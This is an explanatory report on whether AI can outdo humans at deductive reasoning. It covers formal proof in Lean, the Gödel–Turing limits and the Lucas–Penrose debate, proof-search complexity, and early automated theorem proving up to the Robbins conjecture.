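# Whether AI can overtake humans in logical reasoning and solve hard open problems

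## What the question asks and what counts as a proof

Logical reasoning, or deduction, means drawing conclusions that cannot be false if the premises are true. For example, if every multiple of 4 is even and n is a multiple of 4, then n is even, and no later observation could change that. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) can overtake humans at this kind of reasoning is a question partly for computer science and partly for the philosophy of mathematics. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because deduction is the accepted way to establish that a mathematical statement is true.

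A proof is an argument that deduces a statement from axioms (starting assumptions) or earlier theorems, and a statement that has a proof is a theorem. A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as probably true without a proof. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It holds for 4 (2 + 2), 28 (5 + 23) and every other case anyone has tried, but no number of such cases would prove it, because a larger even number could still be an exception, and a single exception would refute it. An open problem is a precisely stated question that no published argument has settled, such as whether an unresolved conjecture is true.

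A finished proof is deductive, but most of the work of finding it is not. In *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, an interview for Quanta Magazine, the number theorist Andrew Granville describes research as a process of experiment and guessing, in which many of the guesses are wrong.

### Four meanings of "overtake"

The claim that "AI will overtake humans in logical reasoning" is too vague to be true or false. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes it as a template with blanks, in which some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality, at some expense and with some human supervision. Each "some" is a blank, so two people can fill them in differently, appear to disagree, and both be right. Four ways of filling them in should be distinguished.

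The least demanding claim is that AI does better than people on problems whose answers the setter already has, such as those in examinations, competitions and benchmarks (standard collections of test questions). These tests are easy to score, and humans can take them too. But the text a model learned from may have included the answer, or a close relative of it. The First Proof project, which Tao describes, tries to avoid this by using research-level problems whose contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online. Even then, the problems are known to be solvable because someone has already solved them.

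An open problem carries no such guarantee. AI may solve one under human direction, where a person picks the problem, perhaps suggests an approach, and abandons attempts that aren't working. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, puts a similar arrangement at the top of its scale of autonomy. The researcher brings an idea or a well-posed question, along with the strategies that have already failed. The AI system then plans and runs the work, and the researcher reviews, steers and verifies it. A success shows what the person and the AI can do together. The AI's share of it depends on what the person contributed, which can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) divides research into four stages that can be used to describe where each contributed, though the division is expressly not meant for assigning credit.

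A much stronger claim is that AI solves open problems without direction, reliably and at acceptable cost. Suppose a system can produce a correct proof from a bare statement, but only once in five hundred tries, or for more money than a mathematics department spends in a year. Most mathematicians would have little reason to hand their work over to it, even though it needs no direction. Tao complains that the public evidence is seldom enough to judge whether a system meets this standard, because developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help. One announced solution therefore shows that success is possible, but not how often it happens. Working without direction is also a matter of degree. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that can draw on all existing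 mathematics with an imagined "MathZero" that would start from the foundations and rediscover the rest. Human mathematicians have the literature, so it seems fairer to compare them with a system that has it too.

Finally, AI might choose the problems and build the theories. Theory building means inventing concepts and frameworks that explain why statements are true, rather than proving a given statement. Tao considers it at least as significant as problem solving. There is no set of correct answers to grade it against. Granville thinks that what counts as interesting or important in mathematics is clearly subjective, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* allows that machines might develop a separate "AI mathematics" that people find uninteresting. Whether theory building will remain human work is a separate dispute.

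The harder of these claims can be true while the easier ones are false. For example, a program could settle one open problem by an enormous search and be useless at a school examination. The comparison also depends on whether "humans" means an average adult, a specialist, or the whole profession over decades. Anyone who solves an open problem has in one sense beaten the whole profession, but many open problems have had only a handful of people look at them. A count of solved problems therefore means little without some idea of how hard people had tried to solve them.

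### Ordinary proof and formal proof

Mathematicians write proofs for one another in a mix of prose and symbols. Bates College's *Proclamations and Proofs* (2012), a lesson for students, proves that the sum of two even integers is even roughly as follows. An integer is even if it is twice some integer. Let m and n be even, so that m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k. Then m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), and since j + k is an integer, m + n is even.

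Nobody doubts this proof, yet it skips steps. Going from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k) uses the distributive law without naming it. The two different letters also matter. *Sum of two evens is even*, an annotated version of the same proof, explains that the definition of "even" supplies some number for m and some number for n, and these need not be the same. The gaps in a research paper are far wider, and half a sentence may stand in for a long argument published elsewhere. Readers fill these gaps from what they know. According to Granville, the main point of an ordinary proof is to persuade, and the community accepts one once many people have examined it from different sides and found that it fits with what they already believe. This works well when there are enough competent readers with enough time.

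Checking a formal proof does not depend on the reader's judgement. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits this definition to David Hilbert: a proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A statement is provable if some such sequence ends with it. A computer can check each step by comparing symbols, without understanding what they mean.

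In practice nobody writes out such sequences by hand. People or machines write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step. The most important one for this report is Lean. Formalisation means translating ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. When a machine does the translating, as *CAM-Bench* (2026) describes, it is called autoformalisation.

### The sum of two even numbers in Lean

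*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's own textbook, works the same example for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With the letters changed to match the proof above, it looks like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
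```

The first line defines n as even when there exists (∃) a number k with n = 2 * k. The next two lines are the statement that m + n is even for any even natural numbers m and n. The labels hm and hn refer to the assumptions that m and n are even.

Everything from "match" onward is the proof. In Lean, a proof that m is even is a pair consisting of a number j and a proof, here called hj, that m = 2 * j. The "match" line extracts these two parts from each assumption. The last line builds a pair for m + n from the number j + k and a proof that m + n = 2 * (j + k). The command "rw", short for "rewrite", produces that proof. It replaces m by 2 * j and n by 2 * k, then expands 2 * (j + k) by the distributive law, which Lean's library stores as Nat.mul_add. Both sides of the equation are now 2 * j + 2 * k, which completes the proof.

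Commands like "rw" are called tactics. *FATE* (2025) explains that a user writes these short, high-level commands and the prover generates the low-level proof from them. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks whether each step of that low-level proof is valid. For this theorem, it confirms that j + k is a natural number, that each substitution replaces equals by equals, and that the library's distributive law applies to these numbers. It also confirms that the finished proof establishes exactly the equation in the statement. If someone writes j * k in place of j + k, the tactic fails and Lean reports an error. If a bug made the tactic report success anyway, the kernel would still reject the result.

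This is why the kernel is small. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own, explains that a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and trust only the program that checks the result. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Spanish technology site Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who checks whether the accounts add up without needing to know the business or how the accounts were produced.

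The kernel certifies something narrower than the truth of a theorem. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) calls it a conditional, and stresses that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose the first line of the example had mistakenly read "∃ k, n = k". Every number would then count as even, and a slightly shorter proof would pass, but the theorem would have nothing to do with evenness. Lean's reference manual therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The manual also gives a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which should include only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Any other entry shows that the proof is incomplete or rests on a further assumption.

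Few users would define evenness themselves, because Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems formalised in Lean, already has "Even". A tutorial from ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, uses it to state this same theorem, at first with the word "sorry" as a placeholder for the proof. Users can state an open problem in Lean in much the same way. In a forum exchange, Best and heather (2023) wrote Goldbach's conjecture as a named statement without trying to prove or disprove it.

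Mathlib is outside the kernel, so the kernel must check its theorems like any others. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Lean*, Mathlib had about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026. Later authors can reuse all of these, so formalisation gets faster as the library grows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) makes this point about lemmas, the smaller results that go into a large proof. Where Mathlib lacks a field's basic definitions, somebody has to write them first.

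### Finding a proof and checking one

Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 attempts to find that 83 divides 8,051, but someone given the factorization 83 × 97 can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the word "certificate", borrowed from cryptography, for a short object that makes a claim easy to check, and they treat formal proofs as certificates in this sense.

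As proofs get longer, finding them quickly becomes much harder than checking them. If a proof takes 30 steps and each step offers 20 plausible moves, there are about 10³⁹ possible sequences, far too many to try, but a checker given the right one has only 30 steps to inspect. Mathematical skill is largely the ability to avoid considering most of those sequences. But this arithmetic applies cleanly only to formal proofs. Experts can take months to check an ordinary proof with wide gaps, because they must find the missing steps themselves.

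Combining an AI that produces unreliable proofs with a reliable checker therefore makes a reliable system. Most of these AI systems are language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers often train further to solve problems. During that further training, a checker can supply a verifiable reward, a signal that the model gets only when an automatic check accepts its answer or proof. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a system in which a coordinating agent delegates tasks to parallel lines of work while a mathematician watches and redirects them. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a problem after training, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents. Making more attempts helps much more when a checker can pick out one that works. *Lectures on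 AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists test-time compute as one ingredient of a research agent, along with the underlying reasoning model and the ability to call tools.

### Mathematics as the test

Mathematics has become the main test of logical reasoning in machines because its premises are explicit, a checker can mark an answer regardless of who produced it or how fluent it sounds, and its problems range continuously in difficulty from school exercises to questions no one has solved. Open problems are also useful because no model can have memorised a published solution, though it may have read most of the ideas that go into one.

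The test leaves out much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. A doctor or a juror starts from premises that may be false, because the scan is blurred or the witness could be mistaken. If the premises are doubtful, a conclusion deduced from them is doubtful too, and the deduction doesn't show how likely they are to be true. Other questions are too vague to prove. Before anyone can prove that a tax is fair, someone has to define "fair", and most of the disagreement is about that definition. Skill at proofs might carry over to problems like these, but even a very hard proof can't show whether it does. Tao's essay addresses a question of this sort, how mathematicians should respond to AI, which he calls political, ethical and cultural, and outside the scope of purely logical argument.

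## 1931 to 1994: Whether logic itself limits machines more than people

In the 1920s David Hilbert and his students hoped to formalize all of mathematics. They wanted axioms that would settle every statement of arithmetic, a proof that those axioms never lead to a contradiction, and a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a given formula is provable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such axioms exist, and that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given formula is provable. Some philosophers and scientists have since taken these results to mean that human reasoning can do something no computer can.

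### What Gödel and Turing proved

Gödel's theorems concern a formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check proofs in it. F must contain basic arithmetic, and it must be consistent, so that no statement is provable in F along with its negation. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns claims about provability into claims about arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when G has no proof in F. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, states the two theorems as follows:

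- **First incompleteness theorem.** If F is consistent, G has no proof in F. If F is also ω-consistent, the negation of G has no proof in F either. (ω-consistency means that F never proves "some number has this property" while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property.)
- **Second incompleteness theorem.** If F is consistent, F has no proof of Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

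So if F is consistent, G is true, because G is true exactly when it has no proof.

Turing showed that no machine can take an arbitrary formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and eventually report whether it is provable. The blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces a passage in which he stresses that this is quite different from what Gödel had shown. Gödel had found particular sentences that a system can neither prove nor refute.

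A short diagonal argument, the type Turing used, connects the two results. All the programs that take one number as input can be put in a numbered list, and C_q(n) means program number q running on input n. Suppose a program A takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if C_q(n) runs forever. In other words, A detects endless computations without false alarms.

1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on one number only, so it is somewhere on the list, say as program k.
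2. A(n, n) and C_k(n) are then the same computation for every n. In particular, A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
3. If A(k, k) halted, C_k(k) would run forever, since A gives no false alarms. But one computation cannot both halt and run forever.
4. So C_k(k) does run forever, and A fails to detect it.

Now let A search all the proofs in F for one showing that C_q(n) runs forever. If F proves only true statements of this kind, then C_k(k) runs forever but F cannot prove that it does, which is a form of Gödel's first theorem.

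Goldbach's conjecture, a problem in ordinary mathematics, is one of these statements about programs. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true exactly when this program runs forever. Logicians use the term Π₁ sentence for a statement that every natural number passes some mechanical test. Goldbach's conjecture, G and Con(F) are all Π₁ sentences.

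### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine applies a finite number of definite rules to a finite number of starting assumptions. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, it has a sentence G that is true but not provable in F, so the machine cannot produce G.
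3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the person is not that machine.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a human mind.

One could repair the machine by giving it G as a new axiom. Lucas answers that the enlarged machine corresponds to a new formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Even a rule that adds Gödel sentences forever is still a definite rule, and the resulting system is still incomplete. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a specific machine and he then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

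Lucas allows that a machine might outdo a human mind in nearly all respects, and he calls the question that defeats it "niggling, even trivial". He does not claim that people are better at mathematics, so even if his argument is entirely right, machines could still solve every open problem that mathematicians now care about.

Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he supposes that the program A above is the procedure mathematicians use to establish that computations never halt. If they know that A is sound, meaning that its results are always correct, they also know that C_k(k) never halts, which A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use any procedure they can know to be sound. He also proposes that the brain uses some undiscovered physics that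 no computer can simulate.

### Can people see that the sentence is true?

The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can see that G is true; nobody disputes the mathematics. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this conditional too. The person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if they know that F is consistent.

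Mathematicians have good reasons to trust a small, familiar system such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. But an F that captured everything a person can do in mathematics might be as complicated as a brain. Hilary Putnam (1995), in his review of *Shadows of the mind*, asks the reader to imagine its program filling a volume the size of the New York telephone book. The program might produce only correct proofs without anyone understanding it well enough to know this. According to Putnam, Lucas confused the everyday belief that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the enormously complex arithmetical statement that one particular program is consistent. Lucas concedes that there is "no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency, and that one can only examine it and see whether it appears consistent.

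Chalmers doubts that a person could avoid this by reasoning, "I am sound, and F describes my reasoning, so F is sound," because he doubts that anyone could know that F describes their reasoning. People cannot discover by introspection which formal system they are. They might learn it from brain science, but then they would be relying on observations that F did not contain, and it is not a contradiction for F plus extra information to prove G.

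Penrose answers in *Shadows of the Mind* that F consists of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on a rule they could not see to be valid. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain is not built out of such rules. One can translate it into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program. Penrose (1996) accepts that a sound procedure whose soundness nobody can perceive is logically possible, but finds it far-fetched. He asks how natural selection could have produced such a procedure for advanced set theory when our ancestors had no use for it. His doubt is reasonable, but it no longer follows from Gödel's theorem. Our ancestors had no use for chess either, and a general ability to learn seems enough to explain how people play it.

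Putnam had suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas replied that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies", since people withdraw a contradiction once they notice it. Penrose similarly says that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. But as Putnam points out in his review, a program that simulated people who correct themselves would also have to retract earlier conclusions, and Gödel's theorem is not about programs of that kind.

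A simple example shows how much difference this makes. A program can accept every Π₁ sentence at first, test it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraw it if a number fails. The program eventually settles on the right answer for each sentence, including the Gödel sentence of every formal system. But while it still accepts a sentence, it has no way to determine whether a later number will fail. That is a serious defect in a mathematician, but human mathematicians who believe an unproved conjecture are in the same position.

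Penrose has a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better because it does not require anyone to examine F. Suppose that I am F. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true. I worked this out using only what F′ contains, but by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove it, so I am not F.

Chalmers traces the contradiction to the assumption "I know that I am sound". It arises for any reasoner that can do arithmetic, reason about its own beliefs, and assert with certainty that those beliefs are consistent. For such a reasoner, there is a sentence H equivalent to "I do not believe H". The reasoner can work out that believing H would make it inconsistent. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe H. But that is what H states, so it now believes H and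 has contradicted itself. Because the argument applies whether or not the reasoner is a machine, the contradiction cannot show that people are not machines.

Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the reasoner asserts only Π₁ sentences. He imagines a reasoner that believes exactly the true Π₁ sentences and can trust itself without contradiction. No computer could be that reasoner, because no program can list exactly the true Π₁ sentences. The example shows that a non-mechanical mind could consistently trust itself, but it gives no reason to think that human minds are like this.

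Raatikainen lists Gödel, Turing, Putnam and Feferman among the many logicians and philosophers who have found such arguments flawed. Feferman thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he still finds that Penrose's argument does nothing to support his view. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that are absolutely unsolvable, but his theorems do not determine which.

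### How long the search for a proof must take

A provable statement may still be out of reach if finding its proof takes too long. In March 1956, Gödel (1956) raised this problem in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He described a machine that takes a formula and a number n, and determines whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. Such a machine is possible despite Turing's result, because it can try all of the finitely many strings of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs for the hardest formula. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

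Finding a proof of n symbols by trying every string from a 50-symbol alphabet takes up to 50ⁿ attempts. Gödel thought it quite possible that some machine needs only about k·n or k·n² steps, for a constant k. He had seen savings of this size in other finite problems, where a clever method replaces N trials with roughly log N steps. If the same held for proofs, he wrote, machines could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, except, as he added in a footnote, for setting up axioms. One would choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further.

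The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* describes it as arguably the first formulation of the P versus NP question, which computer scientists rediscovered in the 1970s. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³ steps. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each since 2000.

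Gödel's problem of finding a proof of length n is in NP, because the proof is a certificate. It is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

If P = NP, some algorithm finds formal proofs in time polynomial in their length n, but it could be too slow to use if the exponent is large. For a proof of a million symbols, n² is 10¹² steps, which take about a quarter of an hour at a billion steps per second, while n¹⁰ is 10⁶⁰ steps, which no computer will ever carry out. Someone might also prove that P = NP without finding a usable algorithm. But if someone found an algorithm with a small exponent, Gödel's prediction would come true, and proving a statement would become routine whenever it had a proof of reasonable length.

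If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists expect, no algorithm finds every short proof in polynomial time. That limit concerns the hardest cases, so a program could still compete with human mathematicians by finding nearly all the proofs anyone wants. People have no known method for the hardest cases either. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed that AI systems had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the difficulty of certain NP problems. Even if they are right, whether P = NP remains open, because the algorithm OpenAI announced is still slower than polynomial, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

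### Open problems with no proof, or no short one

Some mathematical questions cannot be settled from the accepted axioms. The continuum hypothesis, proposed by Georg Cantor in 1878, is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Assuming the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, Gödel showed that they cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, so no person or machine can settle it from those axioms. Either could propose a new axiom, but mathematicians would have to decide whether to accept it, which is the work Gödel set aside in his footnote.

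If Goldbach's conjecture is false, it has a counterexample, and checking that counterexample would refute the conjecture using only the usual axioms of arithmetic. So if those axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, it is true. Anyone who showed that they can do neither would have proved the conjecture, though with assumptions that go beyond those axioms, and a machine could use the same assumptions.

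Other statements have proofs that nobody could write down. Suppose F is consistent, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "S has no proof in F shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a short proof, F could verify that fact and so refute S, which would make F inconsistent. S is therefore true. F can also prove S by checking every shorter string, but every proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With the consistency of F as an extra axiom, this argument becomes a short proof of S. Buss uses formulas of this type in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*.

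No one can calculate in advance how long to search for a proof. If a computable formula could use a statement's length to set a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement, a machine could decide provability by checking every possible proof up to that length, which would contradict Turing's theorem. So a century of failed attempts at a problem doesn't by itself show whether it needs a new idea, a new axiom or a proof too long to write. The theorems apply equally to people and machines here, but in practice a computer can search through and check proofs far longer than any person could read.

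## 1956 to 2016: First predictions and proof by exhaustive search

The people who wrote the first theorem-proving programs faced a more practical problem than those Gödel and Turing had identified. Proofs of the theorems they cared about existed, but a computer had to find them among a huge number of useless sequences of steps. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the best-known early attempt, the Logic Theorist. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) says it was the only working system presented at the 1956 conference where the term "artificial intelligence" originated.

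The Logic Theorist proved theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It mostly worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Its developers called this a heuristic method, meaning one that imitates how people approach a problem and may miss a proof that exists. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. All 38 were already known. The developers wanted to show that a computer could discover proofs at all. Simon later explained, in a passage quoted by History of Information, that they had no intention of contributing to logic and used the book largely because a copy "happened to sit in my bookshelf".

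### The ten-year prediction

Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, is the published version of a banquet speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long passages from it. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also predicted that in the "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. But he warned that there were still very few successful examples of heuristic programs.

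The mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, as Simon and Newell (1958) report in their *Letter to the Editor---Reply*. He was right about the dates, since by 1968 no computer was chess champion (IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov only in 1997) and none had proved an important new theorem. The closest result came in 1966 in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, when a program called SAM V, working interactively with a mathematician, derived a formula that settled a published conjecture. But the conjecture was minor, and it was the mathematician who noticed that the formula settled it.

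### Resolution

Other researchers gave up on imitating people. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program whose method was complete for propositional logic, meaning it would find a proof of any theorem given enough time. It proved more than 200 theorems of *Principia* in under an hour. Wang (1960) thought people had exaggerated the difficulty of mechanising mathematical research because they underestimated what logic and computers could do together.

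In 1965 J. A. Robinson published resolution, a single rule that is enough for the whole of first-order logic. Most theorem provers for that logic still use it. A program first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of statements with "or" between them. It then adds the denial of whatever it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. To prove that 12 is even, it could start with these three clauses:

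1. 12 is a multiple of 4.
2. x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
3. 12 is not even.

Clause 2 is the rule that every multiple of 4 is even, and clause 3 denies the goal by stating that 12 is not even. The program substitutes 12 for x in clause 2, which gives "12 is not a multiple of 4, or 12 is even". Clause 1 contradicts the first half, which leaves "12 is even". That contradicts clause 3, and cancelling the two leaves an empty clause, which can't be true. So if clauses 1 and 2 are true, 12 must be even.

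In general, the rule takes "A or p" and "not p, or B" and concludes "A or B". This is valid because B must hold if p is true, and A must hold if p is false. If a set of clauses is contradictory, a program that keeps resolving every possible pair will eventually reach the empty clause. If the set is not contradictory, the program may run forever, and Turing's theorem implies that it sometimes must. Dean and Naibo note that Robinson called the rule "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented". It is easy to program because it has only one kind of step, but it doesn't specify which pair of clauses to try next.

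### The combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

Suppose a program has ten possible steps at each point and needs a proof twenty steps long. There are 10²⁰ sequences of that length, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to go through them. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about three thousand years, and in any fixed amount of time it could search only three steps deeper. The number of sequences grows tenfold with each added step, and this kind of growth is called combinatorial explosion. Good guidance helps far more than speed. If a program could reliably discard eight of the ten steps at each point, only 2²⁰ sequences would remain, about a million, and the slower computer could try them all in a second.

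A cleverer algorithm can't always avoid the explosion either. Dean and Naibo describe a theorem that Michael Rabin presented in 1974 under the title "Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence". It concerns arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can decide every statement. Rabin and Michael Fischer showed that, for some positive constant c and every sufficiently large n, any such algorithm needs more than 2 to the power 2^(cn) steps on some statement n symbols long. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Like the limits that follow if P ≠ NP, the theorem applies to the hardest statements, which mathematicians may rarely want to prove.

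Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. His two-month survey opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). He found that most of the field's hopes had failed, and he identified one general cause, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. He found that only heuristic methods still worked, meaning programs in which people had stored a great deal of their own experience with the type of problem. Because these programs depended on human intelligence for their success, he considered this a serious setback for AI's more extreme ambitions.

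An introduction to an online copy of Lighthill's report, written decades later, describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council itself that lasted almost a decade. The AI researcher John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers.

Lighthill's arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only a search that tries every sequence. Human mathematicians don't search that way, and the arithmetic doesn't show that machines must. In 1973, however, the only known source of good guidance for a search was a programmer who already understood the problem. Programs that learn their own guidance from data came much later.

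Lighthill also thought computers worked well for checking the finite number of cases that a conventional mathematical proof sometimes leaves unresolved.

### The four-colour theorem

Three years later Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, used a computer in this way on the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. People had tried to prove it since the 1850s.

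Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries. They listed configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries, and proved that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that it can be replaced with something smaller, and any four-colouring of the resulting map can be used to get one for the original. The resulting map has too few countries to need five colours, so the original doesn't need five either. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

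The list had about 1,400 to 2,000 configurations, depending on the version of the proof, and the computer spent more than a thousand hours checking that they were reducible. People alone chose the theorem and the strategy for proving it. Alfred Kempe had used a simpler form of the strategy in a flawed proof of 1879, and Appel and Haken worked out by hand much of the proof that their list was complete.

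The proof was controversial because nobody could read all of it. According to a *Scientific American* article summarised in a newsgroup post by henry (1989), *Computers in mathematical proofs*, a person could at least in principle check it by hand, but could not do so for a newer result. Clement Lam had used 3,000 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer over two years to show that a finite geometry called the projective plane of order 10 does not exist. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, later raised the same difficulty.

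### The Robbins conjecture

In the four-colour proof a computer checked cases for people who already had an argument. Twenty years later a program found an argument itself. The problem came from Boolean algebra, which is the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from just three:

- x + y = y + x
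- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

All three equations hold for "or" and "not". In the third, n(x + y) means "neither x nor y", and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". One or the other holds exactly when x is false, so denying both gives x. The converse is harder to prove, because a system might obey all three equations and still break another Boolean law. Neither Robbins nor his colleague E. V. Huntington could rule this out, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem too.

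*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the theorem-proving group at Argonne National Laboratory settled it. In 1979 Steve Winker began looking for extra conditions that would imply all the Boolean laws. He proved by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that one such condition is the existence of two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). The remaining step was to show that the three equations guarantee such a pair. McCune's program EQP started from the assumption that no such pair exists and searched for a contradiction, as a resolution prover does, but mainly by replacing equals with equals. It found a contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on a single processor and with about 30 megabytes of memory.

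McCune had also restricted the search. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which EQP has to match two short expressions whose terms may come in any order. There are 1,044,569 ways to do this, and one of McCune's restrictions reduces this to 139. Restricting the search meant that EQP might in theory miss a proof.

A second program, Otter, reproduced the proof in full detail, and a simple checker, short enough for people to inspect, confirmed it. According to Hurd, this was the first time a computer had proved something that had defeated "real mathematicians" and produced a proof that others could check. Gina Kolata wrote in the *New York Times* that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. Simon and Newell's prediction had arguably come true after 39 years, depending on whether the theorem counts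 as important. It was new, but few mathematicians outside algebra and logic had any use for it.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

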